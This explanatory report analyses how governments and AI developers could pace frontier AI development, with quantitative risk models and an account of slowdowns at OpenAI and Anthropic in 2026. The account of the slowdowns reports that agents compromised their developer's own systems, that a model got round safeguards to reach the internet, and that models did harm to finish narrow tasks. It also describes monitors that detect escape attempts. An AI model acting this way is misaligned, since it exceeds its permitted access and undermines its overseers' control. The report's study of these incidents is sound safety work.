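The project also considered stricter and looser versions. A government could ban AI from AI research altogether, or allow only models that score below a fixed limit on a capability index. The project thinks a fixed limit would work within one country only if it was fairly high.

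### A risk ceiling

Floors and waiting periods are meant to lower risk by limiting speed, whereas a risk ceiling directly limits the level of risk that outside assessors estimate.

The AI Futures Project's example is an average of roughly 1% per company per month. It starts from a total risk of 40% and three companies with equal and independent risks. If each company has a chance *r* of causing catastrophe in a month, the chance that none of them does so in *n* months is

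(1 − *r*)^(3*n*)

For a total risk of 40%, this has to equal 0.6. Over 18 months there are 54 company-months, so *r* is 0.94%, or about 1%.

Eighteen months, though, is the project's estimate for development at full speed, and the ceiling is supposed to slow development down. If the companies slowed down by the year or so that the project thinks the American lead allows, the dangerous period would last 30 months. At 1% a month, the total would then be about 60%, and keeping it at 40% would require a limit of 0.57% a month. A monthly ceiling therefore does little to limit the total unless it comes with a second limit, either on the length of the dangerous period or on the total itself.

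The project expects the risk to be lower in the early months than later, so the maximum for any one month would have to be higher than the average. Even an average of 1% a month, spread over 730 hours, is about 14,000 times the one-in-a-billion hourly risk that US aviation rules allow. The 1% is each company's risk of causing a permanent loss of human control.

Because safeguards help a company stay under a ceiling, it might choose a method that is ten times less efficient but safer. It might stop training on its models' written reasoning, so that the models don't learn to hide their actual reasoning. It could also write plans for training runs that produce a more capable model than expected, and give a named person the power to withdraw a dangerous model.

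Companies would have less reason to do research that pays off only years later, since the assessors look at near-term risk. The assessments could also miss effects on other developers, such as the chance that a rival steals a new model. There is also little precedent. The rule would require numerical estimates of risk, and METR's published risk report on several companies does not include them.

If a company influenced the assessors, favouritism would be hard to prove, because an assessor who was lenient could claim to have judged honestly. With compute floors, a company that bribed an official to ignore forbidden training would still leave evidence in its records of chip use.

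### Other things a government could limit

The AI Futures Project lists several more options without recommending them. A government could restrict the supply of chips, make companies leave some chips idle, or limit what human researchers do. It could also tax research compute or subsidise safety work instead of setting minimum shares. Requiring companies to publish all their research would make capability work less profitable, but the project would save that for an international agreement.

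### How to choose

| Method | What it restricts | What inspectors must see | Effect on progress | How a company could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Customers' access | Who can use the model | Little effect on internal models | Call a wide release a preview |
| Pause, all chips serving customers | All training and research on the company's chips | That no chip trains or improves a model | Frontier training stops | Stockpile data beforehand; buy data from a friendly customer |
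| Compute floors (70% and 25%) | Chips for capability research | How the company uses its chips; published safety work | Slows mostly the early stages | Pass off research as customer work; abuse exemptions from publication |
| Waiting period (nine months) | New models' work on AI research | Which model does which research | Slows mostly the later, faster stages | Disguise research as testing; use new models to improve old ones |
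| Risk ceiling (about 1% a month) | Assessed risk | Nearly everything that affects safety | Depends on how fast safety improves | Put pressure on the assessors |

The choice depends first on how much time there is to prepare. If a dangerous model already exists and nobody has set up inspections, a pause in which all chips serve customers is the only strong measure that a government could enforce quickly. Compute floors need auditors who can check how a company uses its chips. For a waiting period, the auditors must also judge what the models are working on, and a risk ceiling needs several competent assessors with deep access. The AI Futures Project would introduce the options in this order, but it would choose between compute floors and waiting periods rather than use both. The one exception is a safety floor, which it would allow alongside a waiting period. It suggests that companies start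 trying out a safety floor of 5–20% now.

The ceiling depends on trust in the assessors more than the other options do. The project thinks a well-run ceiling would be the best of its options, but a badly run one could crowd out rules that are harder to game. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, also likes the ceiling best and would complement it with a minimum share of compute for safety. Where companies or politicians could easily pressure the assessors, floors are better because they apply the same numbers to every company.

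Deciding where the risk is concentrated and what to do about it is harder. The project believes that most of the danger comes late, which favours a waiting period or a ceiling. But slowing down late also means spending longer with the most dangerous models. Gan compared the methods under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. Compute floors always lowered the chance of catastrophe, by 15 to 71 percentage points, as did a pause that moved the freed research chips into safety work, by 21 to 68 points. The effect of a waiting period ranged from a 36-point reduction in risk to a 12-point increase, and that of a ceiling from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase. Both late slowdowns worked well when safety research became more productive with better models or more chips, or when the danger continued after the period of rapid progress.

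Floors are therefore the safer choice for a government that doesn't know how productive late safety research will be, provided that it raises them as companies buy more chips. A waiting period makes more sense if the main fear is runaway self-improvement and there is good reason to think researchers can make use of extra months with stronger models. A government should not set a ceiling until the assessors have a record of making numerical estimates and standing up to the companies. Staged release is worth adding to any of these policies for models that customers could badly misuse.

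## A worked example: an 18-month advance with a 12-month limit on delay

A government that sets a risk ceiling will probably also want to limit how long it holds AI back, because a long enough delay lets a rival take the lead. These two limits may conflict. If safety research is not productive enough, a company can stay under the risk ceiling only by waiting longer than the delay limit allows. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out how productive safety research has to be for both limits to hold.

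The example uses figures that the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example", in which the advance from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of a permanent loss of human control. The limit on delay, also based on the project's estimates, is 12 months, so the company has at most 30 months in total. The limit applies to every level of capability along the way because a rival could overtake the company at any of them.

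### From monthly danger to total risk

The hazard is the rate per month at which catastrophe strikes, provided that it has not struck already. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

The formula is exponential because surviving a period means surviving every month of it, so the monthly chances multiply. With a hazard of 0.01 a month, the chance of surviving one month is about 0.99, and the chance of surviving a year is about 0.99^12, or 0.89. *H* for the year is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and e^(−0.12) is also about 0.89, so the risk for the year is about 11%.

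A 75% risk means that e^(−*H*) is one quarter, so *H* is ln 4, or about 1.39. Halving *H* lowers the risk to 50%, and halving it again lowers the risk to 29%.

Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6% each. A company that slows down just enough to meet this ceiling uses exactly the 12 months of permitted delay, if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

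### Three uses for the same chips

The company's compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold in 18 months. At full speed, 50% of it goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Capability rises at a speed of

(the AI's skill at research) × √(compute used for capability research)

Over the 18 months, the AI's skill at research rises tenfold. Multiplying this by the square root of an eightfold increase, about 2.8, makes research 28 times as fast as it was at the start. Capability rises slowly for more than a year and then rapidly. The last three months account for half of the capability range and three quarters of the cumulative hazard.

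Each extra 0.69 of safety knowledge, *S*, halves all later danger. If the company spends a share *s* of its compute on safety research, *S* grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%))

Half of the usual progress needs no dedicated chips, because the company learns something from watching its models in use. At the usual 5% share, the bracket equals 1, and a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger. If every chip did safety research, *s* / 5% would be 20 and the bracket would be 2.74, so 20 times the compute would bring less than three times the knowledge. The company would then need 2.9 months to halve the danger, compared with about eight months at the usual rate.

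### Can both promises hold?

Without any safety knowledge, the final AI would have a hazard of 2.82 a month from use alone, making a catastrophe 94% likely within a month. The minimum time needed to make it safe enough can be calculated in four steps.

1. The hazard is 2.82 / 0.0492, or about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Bringing it down to the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings, since 2^5.8 is about 57.
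3. At 2.9 months each, these take about 17 months of full safety effort (17.2 before rounding).
4. The company has 18 + 12 = 30 months, so safety research must be at least 17.2 / 30 = 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes.

If safety research were half as productive, the company would need 34 months. The government could not then keep both promises under any policy, because neither pausing nor reordering the work produces knowledge faster than full effort does. It would have to accept more danger or more delay.

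The calculation also favors the company, because it sets aside no chips for building the AI and counts only the danger of using the final AI, not the danger of the steps that lead to it. So passing the test does not prove that a workable policy exists.

### Learn, then replay

Gan therefore constructs one, called "learn-then-replay". The company spends the first year using all its compute for safety research while its AI stays at the Automated Coder level. It then carries out the 18 months of development it would otherwise have started with, so every capability arrives exactly a year late. By then, this development takes an eighth of the company's chips instead of half, and the other seven eighths can continue safety research.

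Gan assumes that, at full speed, moving to stronger models is as dangerous as using them, so the final hazard doubles and the company needs 6.8 halvings instead of 5.8. At the assumed productivity, the year of learning supplies 4.1 halvings and the replay another 5.8, for a total of 9.9. The policy therefore still works if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as assumed (6.8 / 9.9). Whether another policy could keep both promises between 0.57 and 0.69 is an open question.

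If safety research is as productive as assumed, learn-then-replay leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% risk. The hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the development and reaches it only at the very end, in the worst case.

The company needs the extra safety work during the replay to stay under the ceiling. If it went back to its usual 5% after the year of learning, it would need a productivity of 1.08, which breaks the ceiling even if Gan's assumption were right. The total risk would still be only about 9%, so a year of safety research followed by business as usual could achieve most of the reduction in risk while violating the rule.

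A later pause is sometimes better than an immediate one. If safety research triples in productivity as AI improves and half of the early lessons go out of date, a 12-month safety pause works best when it starts in month 9.2. It then lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. A company that doesn't know which assumptions hold gives up little by pausing early, whereas waiting could leave it with a more dangerous AI before it has learned how to control that AI. At full speed, the company would exceed the ceiling after 13 months.

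### What customers lose

Gan values services by the square root of the compute that customers get, adjusted for the quality of the AI. The loss depends on how much the government knows about safety research when it writes the rule.

If the government can rule out only productivities below 0.69, all the spare chips have to go to safety research and customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

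If the government knows that safety research is at least as productive as assumed, the company can learn for just 7.5 months. During the replay, it gives 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value and about half of the two-year value. The risk is again 8% if productivity is exactly as assumed.

Better evidence about safety research would therefore spare customers most of the loss. The five-year percentages understate how large that loss would feel, though, because compute grows about a thousandfold over five years and the later years dominate the total. Five years of full-speed service are worth nearly 14 times as much as the first two. Someone who depends on AI at work would care more about the two-year figures.

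Paying for the chips could be a bigger obstacle. A company that serves no customers for 30 months has no sales, yet its compute is supposed to grow 32-fold in that time. In a companion paper on the use of compute, Gan notes that one frontier developer buys most of its compute through multi-year commitments. Such commitments would keep the chips coming for a while, but the company would still have to pay for them. The stricter version of learn-then-replay probably needs funding from a government or very patient investors. The model leaves out that cost.

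### Fixing the risk or fixing the dates

Under a risk ceiling, the permitted risk stays the same, and the delay depends on how well safety research works. Compute floors instead fix the share of chips for capability research, and safety knowledge has no effect on how fast capability rises, so each capability arrives on a predictable date but with an uncertain level of risk.

Gan compares the two rules after setting each to cause a 12-month delay at the assumed productivity. The floors leave 7.7% of compute for capability research and reserve 25% for safety. Under the ceiling, the company slows down only as much as it must. Full-speed development carries a 75% risk in every row.

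| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the ceiling | Risk under the ceiling | Delay under the floors | Risk under the floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 12 months | 65% | 12 months | 16% |
| Half as high | 25 months | 82% | 12 months | 40% |
| A quarter as high | 52 months | 95% | 12 months | 60% |

The ceiling does badly because a lower monthly hazard can still add up to more risk over a longer period. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives an *H* of 1.48 and a risk of 77%. So keeping both promises does not guarantee that a government faces less risk than it would by racing. Learn-then-replay lowers the risk to 8% by doing a great deal of safety research early, which a ceiling permits but does not require.

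The comparison depends partly on holding the full-speed risk at 75%. If the AI systems are just as dangerous as before and only the research becomes half as productive, the full-speed risk rises to 94%. The ceiling then lowers the risk to 88% instead of raising it, but this takes 33 months of delay, so the ceiling misses the deadline in both cases.

Fixed dates can also give false comfort, because the company can meet every date in the plan without becoming any safer. If safety research achieves nothing, the floors raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model. A waiting period that causes the same one-year delay raises it by 16.8 points.

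### Changing one input at a time

Gan derives the 8.3% productivity figure from a judgement, not a measurement. The AI Futures Project judged that a risk ceiling could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a different policy, a 12-month pause at the start, with compute standing still and safety research continuing at its usual rate. A year of that research multiplies later danger by e^(−12 × 0.086), or 0.36, which lowers *H* from 1.39 to 0.49. The danger during the pause adds 0.02, and the total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40% risk.

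A more pessimistic guess can reverse the answer. Suppose the same pause would leave a 60% risk instead of 40%, while the risk at full speed is still 75%. By Gan's calculation, a month of ordinary safety research would then remove only 3.6% of later danger. The company would need 31.5 months of full safety effort to meet the same ceiling, but it has only 30.

The table changes one assumption at a time. Gan reports the productivity figures in the first and last rows, and the others follow from the same equations. Productivity is given relative to the value fitted for each row, so a figure above 1 means the policy fails even if that value is right.

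| Assumption | Months of full safety effort needed | Months available | Productivity any policy needs | Productivity learn-then-replay needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 17.2 | 30 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Early pause leaves 50% risk, not 40% | 21.7 | 30 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Early pause leaves 60% risk | 31.5 | 30 | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Delay limit of 6 months, not 12 | 17.2 | 24 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Ceiling of 1% a month per company, not 1.6% | 19.3 | 30 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
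| Full-speed risk of 25%, same ceiling | 10.5 | 30 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Full-speed advance of 36 months, ceiling reset to 1.2% | 24.1 | 48 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

A lower full-speed risk makes the promises much easier to keep, but only if the government doesn't respond by demanding a lower ceiling. Many forecasters put the risk lower. Gan cites Samotsvety Forecasting's 25% estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10%. These cover different periods and events, so they are not direct substitutes for the 75%. In Gan's own runs with lower risks, the ceiling falls in proportion, so the required productivities stay at 0.57 and 0.69.

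A slower advance leaves more time for research, but customers lose more service value. With a 36-month advance, the strict version of learn-then-replay gives up 43% of five-year service value because customers wait until month 48.

Learn-then-replay depends most on early lessons staying useful. If half of the safety knowledge goes out of date as AI advances from the Automated Coder to the final level, the policy needs a productivity of 1.07 and fails at the assumed value. That much knowledge could easily go out of date. Amodei believes that researchers could learn little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, and the example covers a much larger jump in capability in less time.

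The assumptions about compute are easier to check, and Gan compares them with Anthropic's figures in the companion paper. The company's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, as in the example, although Gan calls this a fast case. Paying customers accounted for at most 27–38% of that spending, less than the assumed 45%. In one week of 2026, safety work used about 6% of research compute, whereas in the example it gets 5% of all compute.

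Gan also stops counting danger once AI can beat top experts, assuming that such an AI, if still under control, can help make its successors safe. For anyone who expects the next step, to superintelligence, to be at least as dangerous, the 8% covers only the part of the transition's risk that comes before that step.

### Rivals that respond

The company in the example obeys the rule. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three companies instead choose their own speed, and each can win customers by finishing first. They complete the advance in 18 months. A common rule chosen to serve all three would stretch it to 69 months, far beyond the 30 the delay limit allows. The pace the companies would choose together may therefore be too slow for a country that fears being overtaken.

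The foreign rival appears in the example only as the 12-month limit. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a second country that starts six months behind and races throughout. If the leading country races too, the worldwide risk is 80%. A risk ceiling in the leading country raises the worldwide risk to 97%, although the same ceiling lowers the risk from that country's own AI when Gan leaves out the rival. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, which gives the follower time to almost catch up, and the follower's AI is then highly capable but less safe.

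A 12-month pause for safety research at the start does much better, lowering the worldwide risk to 29%. This result assumes that the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other country's AI. If the follower's development stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, the worldwide risk is 99% when both race and 94% with the pause. The pause helps so little in that case because a year of safety research in the leading country would do little about the danger from AI built elsewhere.

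## What developers have slowed on their own

No developer has tried anything like the year of safety research in Gan's example, but during 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed particular pieces of work, usually for a few weeks and often after something had gone wrong. These slowdowns are most useful if the work would otherwise have gone ahead, if the company's overall progress also slowed, and if the people and chips freed up went to safety work.

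| Start (2026) | Company | What it slowed | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Public access to Claude Mythos Preview | About two months | The model's hacking ability |
| Late July | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Securing its systems after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Summer | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Too little evidence of alignment |
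| August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, longer in some cases | Time to add monitoring and strengthen test environments |
| Autumn | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Filters below the standard that stronger models need |
| November | Anthropic | Start of pretraining for its next generation | At least six weeks | Security of the weights and quality of alignment |
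| November | Anthropic | Use of new frontier models to improve later ones | 14 days for each model | First step towards a limit on self-improvement |

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software through Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The staged release gave defenders about a two-month head start over attackers who might have used the model.

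Anthropic presumably gave up some revenue by not selling wider access in April. But the restriction applied to customers, not Anthropic's own researchers, so it probably did not slow work on the next model.

### OpenAI's summer pause

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that its agents had compromised its own research systems. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work under tighter restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns.

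Some of the slowdown was ordinary repair work, since any company would stop running untrusted code on systems that its own software had just broken into, whatever it thought about pacing. OpenAI went further by keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the two-week pause. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it explained that it first wanted more evidence of aligned behaviour from smaller runs. On 7 August it found early signs that Astra, its next model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. From then on Astra could run only in the most secure research environments, and many jobs had to wait until engineers moved them there.

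OpenAI published unusually good evidence that researchers found other uses for the chips. In the reinforcement learning work that the company analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. The other models must therefore already have had almost three times as much computing power as Astra, so the total fell by only about 2%.

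Chip use is an imperfect measure of progress, since experiments on a weaker model may teach researchers less. But in August, OpenAI's active experimenters also ran more experiments per person than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. The restrictions slowed work on one model much more than they slowed the company's research as a whole.

At first, between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning went to runs that tested the new safety and security measures. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment jobs to the secure environments before moving other work.

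The new monitoring may slow OpenAI's research more than the pause did. It covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the inference compute for that work. With a fixed number of chips, the company would do about a sixth less of the work for as long as the monitoring lasts, while a two-week pause takes up less than 4% of a year.

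OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the July shutdown and its aftermath can have delayed that model by at most about seven weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. That description fits the July break-in, so Lotz may be referring to the same slowdown.

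### Anthropic's partial pause

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower than the headlines suggested. On 30 July the company had reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems after a mistake in an outside firm's test environment gave them internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, which had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

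Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own cybersecurity tests. For several weeks, it also stopped using the riskier training environments, where a model practises tasks during reinforcement learning. By 1 September most reinforcement learning had resumed, and the remaining environments were still paused pending manual review or better monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

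Anthropic used the time to build a system that scans a model's actions as it works. If the model seems to be trying to escape its test environment, the system ends the task and alerts a human. The company also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Both measures responded directly to what had gone wrong, and resuming without them would have been reckless, so here too part of the pause was spent on repairs.

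Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy since April, and each team had to meet security targets before it could go back. Customers bore most of the effect, because product teams stopped developing new features. Capability research lost fewer people, though some pretraining researchers moved to safeguards and security.

A commentator called Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed both companies' pauses but wanted the next one to come "before there's any absurd loss of control events". *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards. Adler called the pauses a good first step, but he wanted predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down" and thought serious preventive controls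 were still missing.

### Anthropic's November measures

The steps Amodei announced on 30 November come closer to what Roon wanted, because Anthropic says no incident prompted them. The best known is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in starting to pretrain its next generation of models. Pretraining is the first stage of training. Anthropic's other research continues.

Some reporters described it as a six-week release delay, as in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic has separately held back the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. That hold has no fixed length.

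#### What six weeks buys

Amodei called a six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up half its lead. But Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. By that estimate, each week of postponed pretraining delays those capabilities by about half a day at most.

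The effect is small, probably because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the run that starts in January can use what they find. Lifland and Amodei can therefore both be right. Anthropic's next generation of models may reach customers six weeks late and lose sales to OpenAI, while Anthropic's research continues almost unaffected.

Anthropic says it wants to protect the new model's weights better, and improve the model's alignment, before the model exists. The pause would be a very poor way to simply gain time. But weights are much easier to protect before a thief has copied them, so six weeks of security work could be far more useful than a three-day delay. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the company would have done this work anyway, or whether the run would really have been ready to start in November. Training runs often slip for technical reasons, and a company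 could present such a slip as caution.

The 14-day waiting period should have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps using it. Lifland projects that using it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The rule applies only to models that "advance the frontier", and people could disagree about which models do. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait, which is now less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei recommends for the whole industry.

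#### Releases and staff

The hold on releases costs Anthropic sales, but the company had its own reasons to be careful. Earlier in the year the US government had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks, and serious misuse of the next model could have led to a harsher response.

Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring. This restriction has received less attention than the company's other one, but it matters more for pacing because it is one of the few voluntary measures that directly limit what a developer's own researchers can do with their best model. Its effect on research depends on how long it lasted and what the researchers used instead. If they used the previous model, they probably lost little.

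Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff had already left its main capability teams for safety and security work. More than 100 others are now following them, including several of the most senior leaders of capability research. The people moving are a small share of the company's thousands of employees, but headcount probably understates the effect.

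AI agents now do much of the routine work in AI research, but people still choose what to try. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were putting in 3.1 working days for every day worked by a human, but humans set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Moving a senior research leader to safety work could therefore slow capability work more than moving several engineers whose tasks an agent can take over. It also adds experienced people to safety work, which makes it perhaps the most promising of the November measures. A year from now it should be clear how many of those who moved have gone back to capability work.

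None of the earlier measures had an obvious effect on Anthropic's overall speed. In November, after the summer pause, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The November measures are too recent to show up in any such estimate.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

There is much less on the public record about the other large developers. Hassabis and Musk endorsed pacing in September, and Meta's chief AI scientist had signed the July statement. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter and notes that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days before Amodei's first essay. None of these endorsements commits a company to delay a training run or hold back a model. But a developer could slow down without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement is not good evidence that it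 is racing.

On 29 November, the day before Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on AI that improves AI, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the performance of its Gemini models, Constantin reports. The company was not breaking a promise, and "self-improvement" is a broad term. Amodei points out that developers have for years used AI for routine jobs such as making their chips' calculations more efficient, which is a long way from a model that builds its own successor. Still, if self-improvement is already producing better products, a company that limits it while others don't gives its rivals an advantage.

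OpenAI's latest statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, is also about limits that do not yet exist. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. It was published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, responded, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." This criticism of the November statement is fair, though it ignores OpenAI's summer pause.

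### Are the companies sincere?

The suspicion that pacing is good publicity comes partly from the timing of the companies' announcements. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic's June call for a way to slow down came days after it reportedly filed for a stock offering at a valuation near $1 trillion. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly preparing offerings when they disclosed their training pauses in August. Nolan thought they were competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left.

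Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. They dipped below the $83 offering price the following week, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. On the day Amodei announced the delay, they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise does not prove that investors liked the delay, but it is hard to argue that they punished Anthropic for it.

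Amodei would not necessarily see that as a problem. His strategy, the "Race to the Top", relies on caution being good for business. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. Some evidence suggests that commitments do spread this way. Within hours of Amodei's first essay, Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

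A safety measure with a commercial motive can therefore still be worth something, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do when caution would hurt its business. Amodei answers that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the company sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do the right thing and at other times is deeply disappointing. He has since added that circumstances sometimes force the company to act as it does, which makes its motives hard to infer from its actions.

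Mowshowitz objects mainly to Anthropic's strategy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that the company is racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead the race to the top, and that this pushes others to do both. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote, although he thinks the example works better from first. This weakens the case for staying ahead. If Anthropic would keep most of its influence in second place, it could accept a much longer delay than six weeks.

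The charge of regulatory capture fits the voluntary measures less well, because so far they restrict only Anthropic, and the waiting period Amodei wants in law is stricter than the one he has adopted. Karpf's objection to the industry policing itself applies even if Amodei is sincere.

Responding to OpenAI's critics in September, Altman admitted that giving more attention to safety would have a cost, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Such confidence is also commercially valuable, especially before a stock offering. Outsiders can learn more from how OpenAI used its chips than from its stated reasons.

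### Who can stop, and what it costs

Inside a company, stopping one task is now fairly easy. If OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. They do not need to show that the model is dangerous before pausing, which is sensible for an emergency rule.

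Postponing a whole generation of models affects every team's plans and the company's future sales, so the decision falls to the company's top leaders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the main risk decisions. The company will judge for itself in January whether it has made enough progress to start pretraining.

Until February, cautious staff at Anthropic could have pointed to a written promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company's safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic said it dropped the promise because the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that it had hoped for (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anyone who wants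 a pause now has to persuade the leadership that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, usually before there is clear proof of danger.

That argument is somewhat easier to win at Anthropic because the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This protects a board that chooses to slow down but does not oblige it to, because directors could also argue that humanity benefits most if Anthropic stays in front.

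Over a longer period, investors are likely to favour speed, whatever they did on 30 November. In August, while both companies were still private, Heath wrote in *Will Anthropic slow down* (2026) that it was hard to imagine the market not reacting strongly to OpenAI's pause and extra monitoring if the company had been publicly traded. The direct cost of the break-in was modest. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate it probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Delaying the next model could cost far more in lost sales, but nobody can calculate that amount exactly.

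Multi-year contracts for computing power add to the pressure, because a company has to pay for the chips whether or not it trains anything. A manager who loses permission to use them for one project will look for another, as happened at OpenAI in August. OpenAI concluded that discussions about pacing should cover what to do with restricted compute.

When computing capacity is short, a developer that slows its research can earn money by moving some of its research chips to paying customers, at least until a rival releases something better. In September OpenAI was so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

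## Checking that a developer has really slowed down

Almost everything the public knows about the slowdowns of 2026 comes from the companies that slowed down. OpenAI itself published the figures on where its chips went in August, and only Anthropic can check whether its researchers really wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Both companies may well be telling the truth, but a rival deciding whether to slow down too will want someone outside the companies to have checked their claims.

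### What an outsider has to check

A company could break a pacing promise without outsiders noticing. It could use more chips for capability research than it admits, let new models do AI research too early, build far stronger models than it releases, or describe capability research as safety work.

The best evidence of how a company divides its compute is the job records from its data centres, which list what ran on which chips and for which team. Infrastructure and finance staff can see these records, but outsiders usually get a summary, which can mislead just because of the period it covers. Anthropic's 6% figure for safety work, for instance, covers a single week and counts only research compute.

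An auditor needs logs of what a developer's agents worked on to find out which models do AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, so any bias in those models also biases the estimate.

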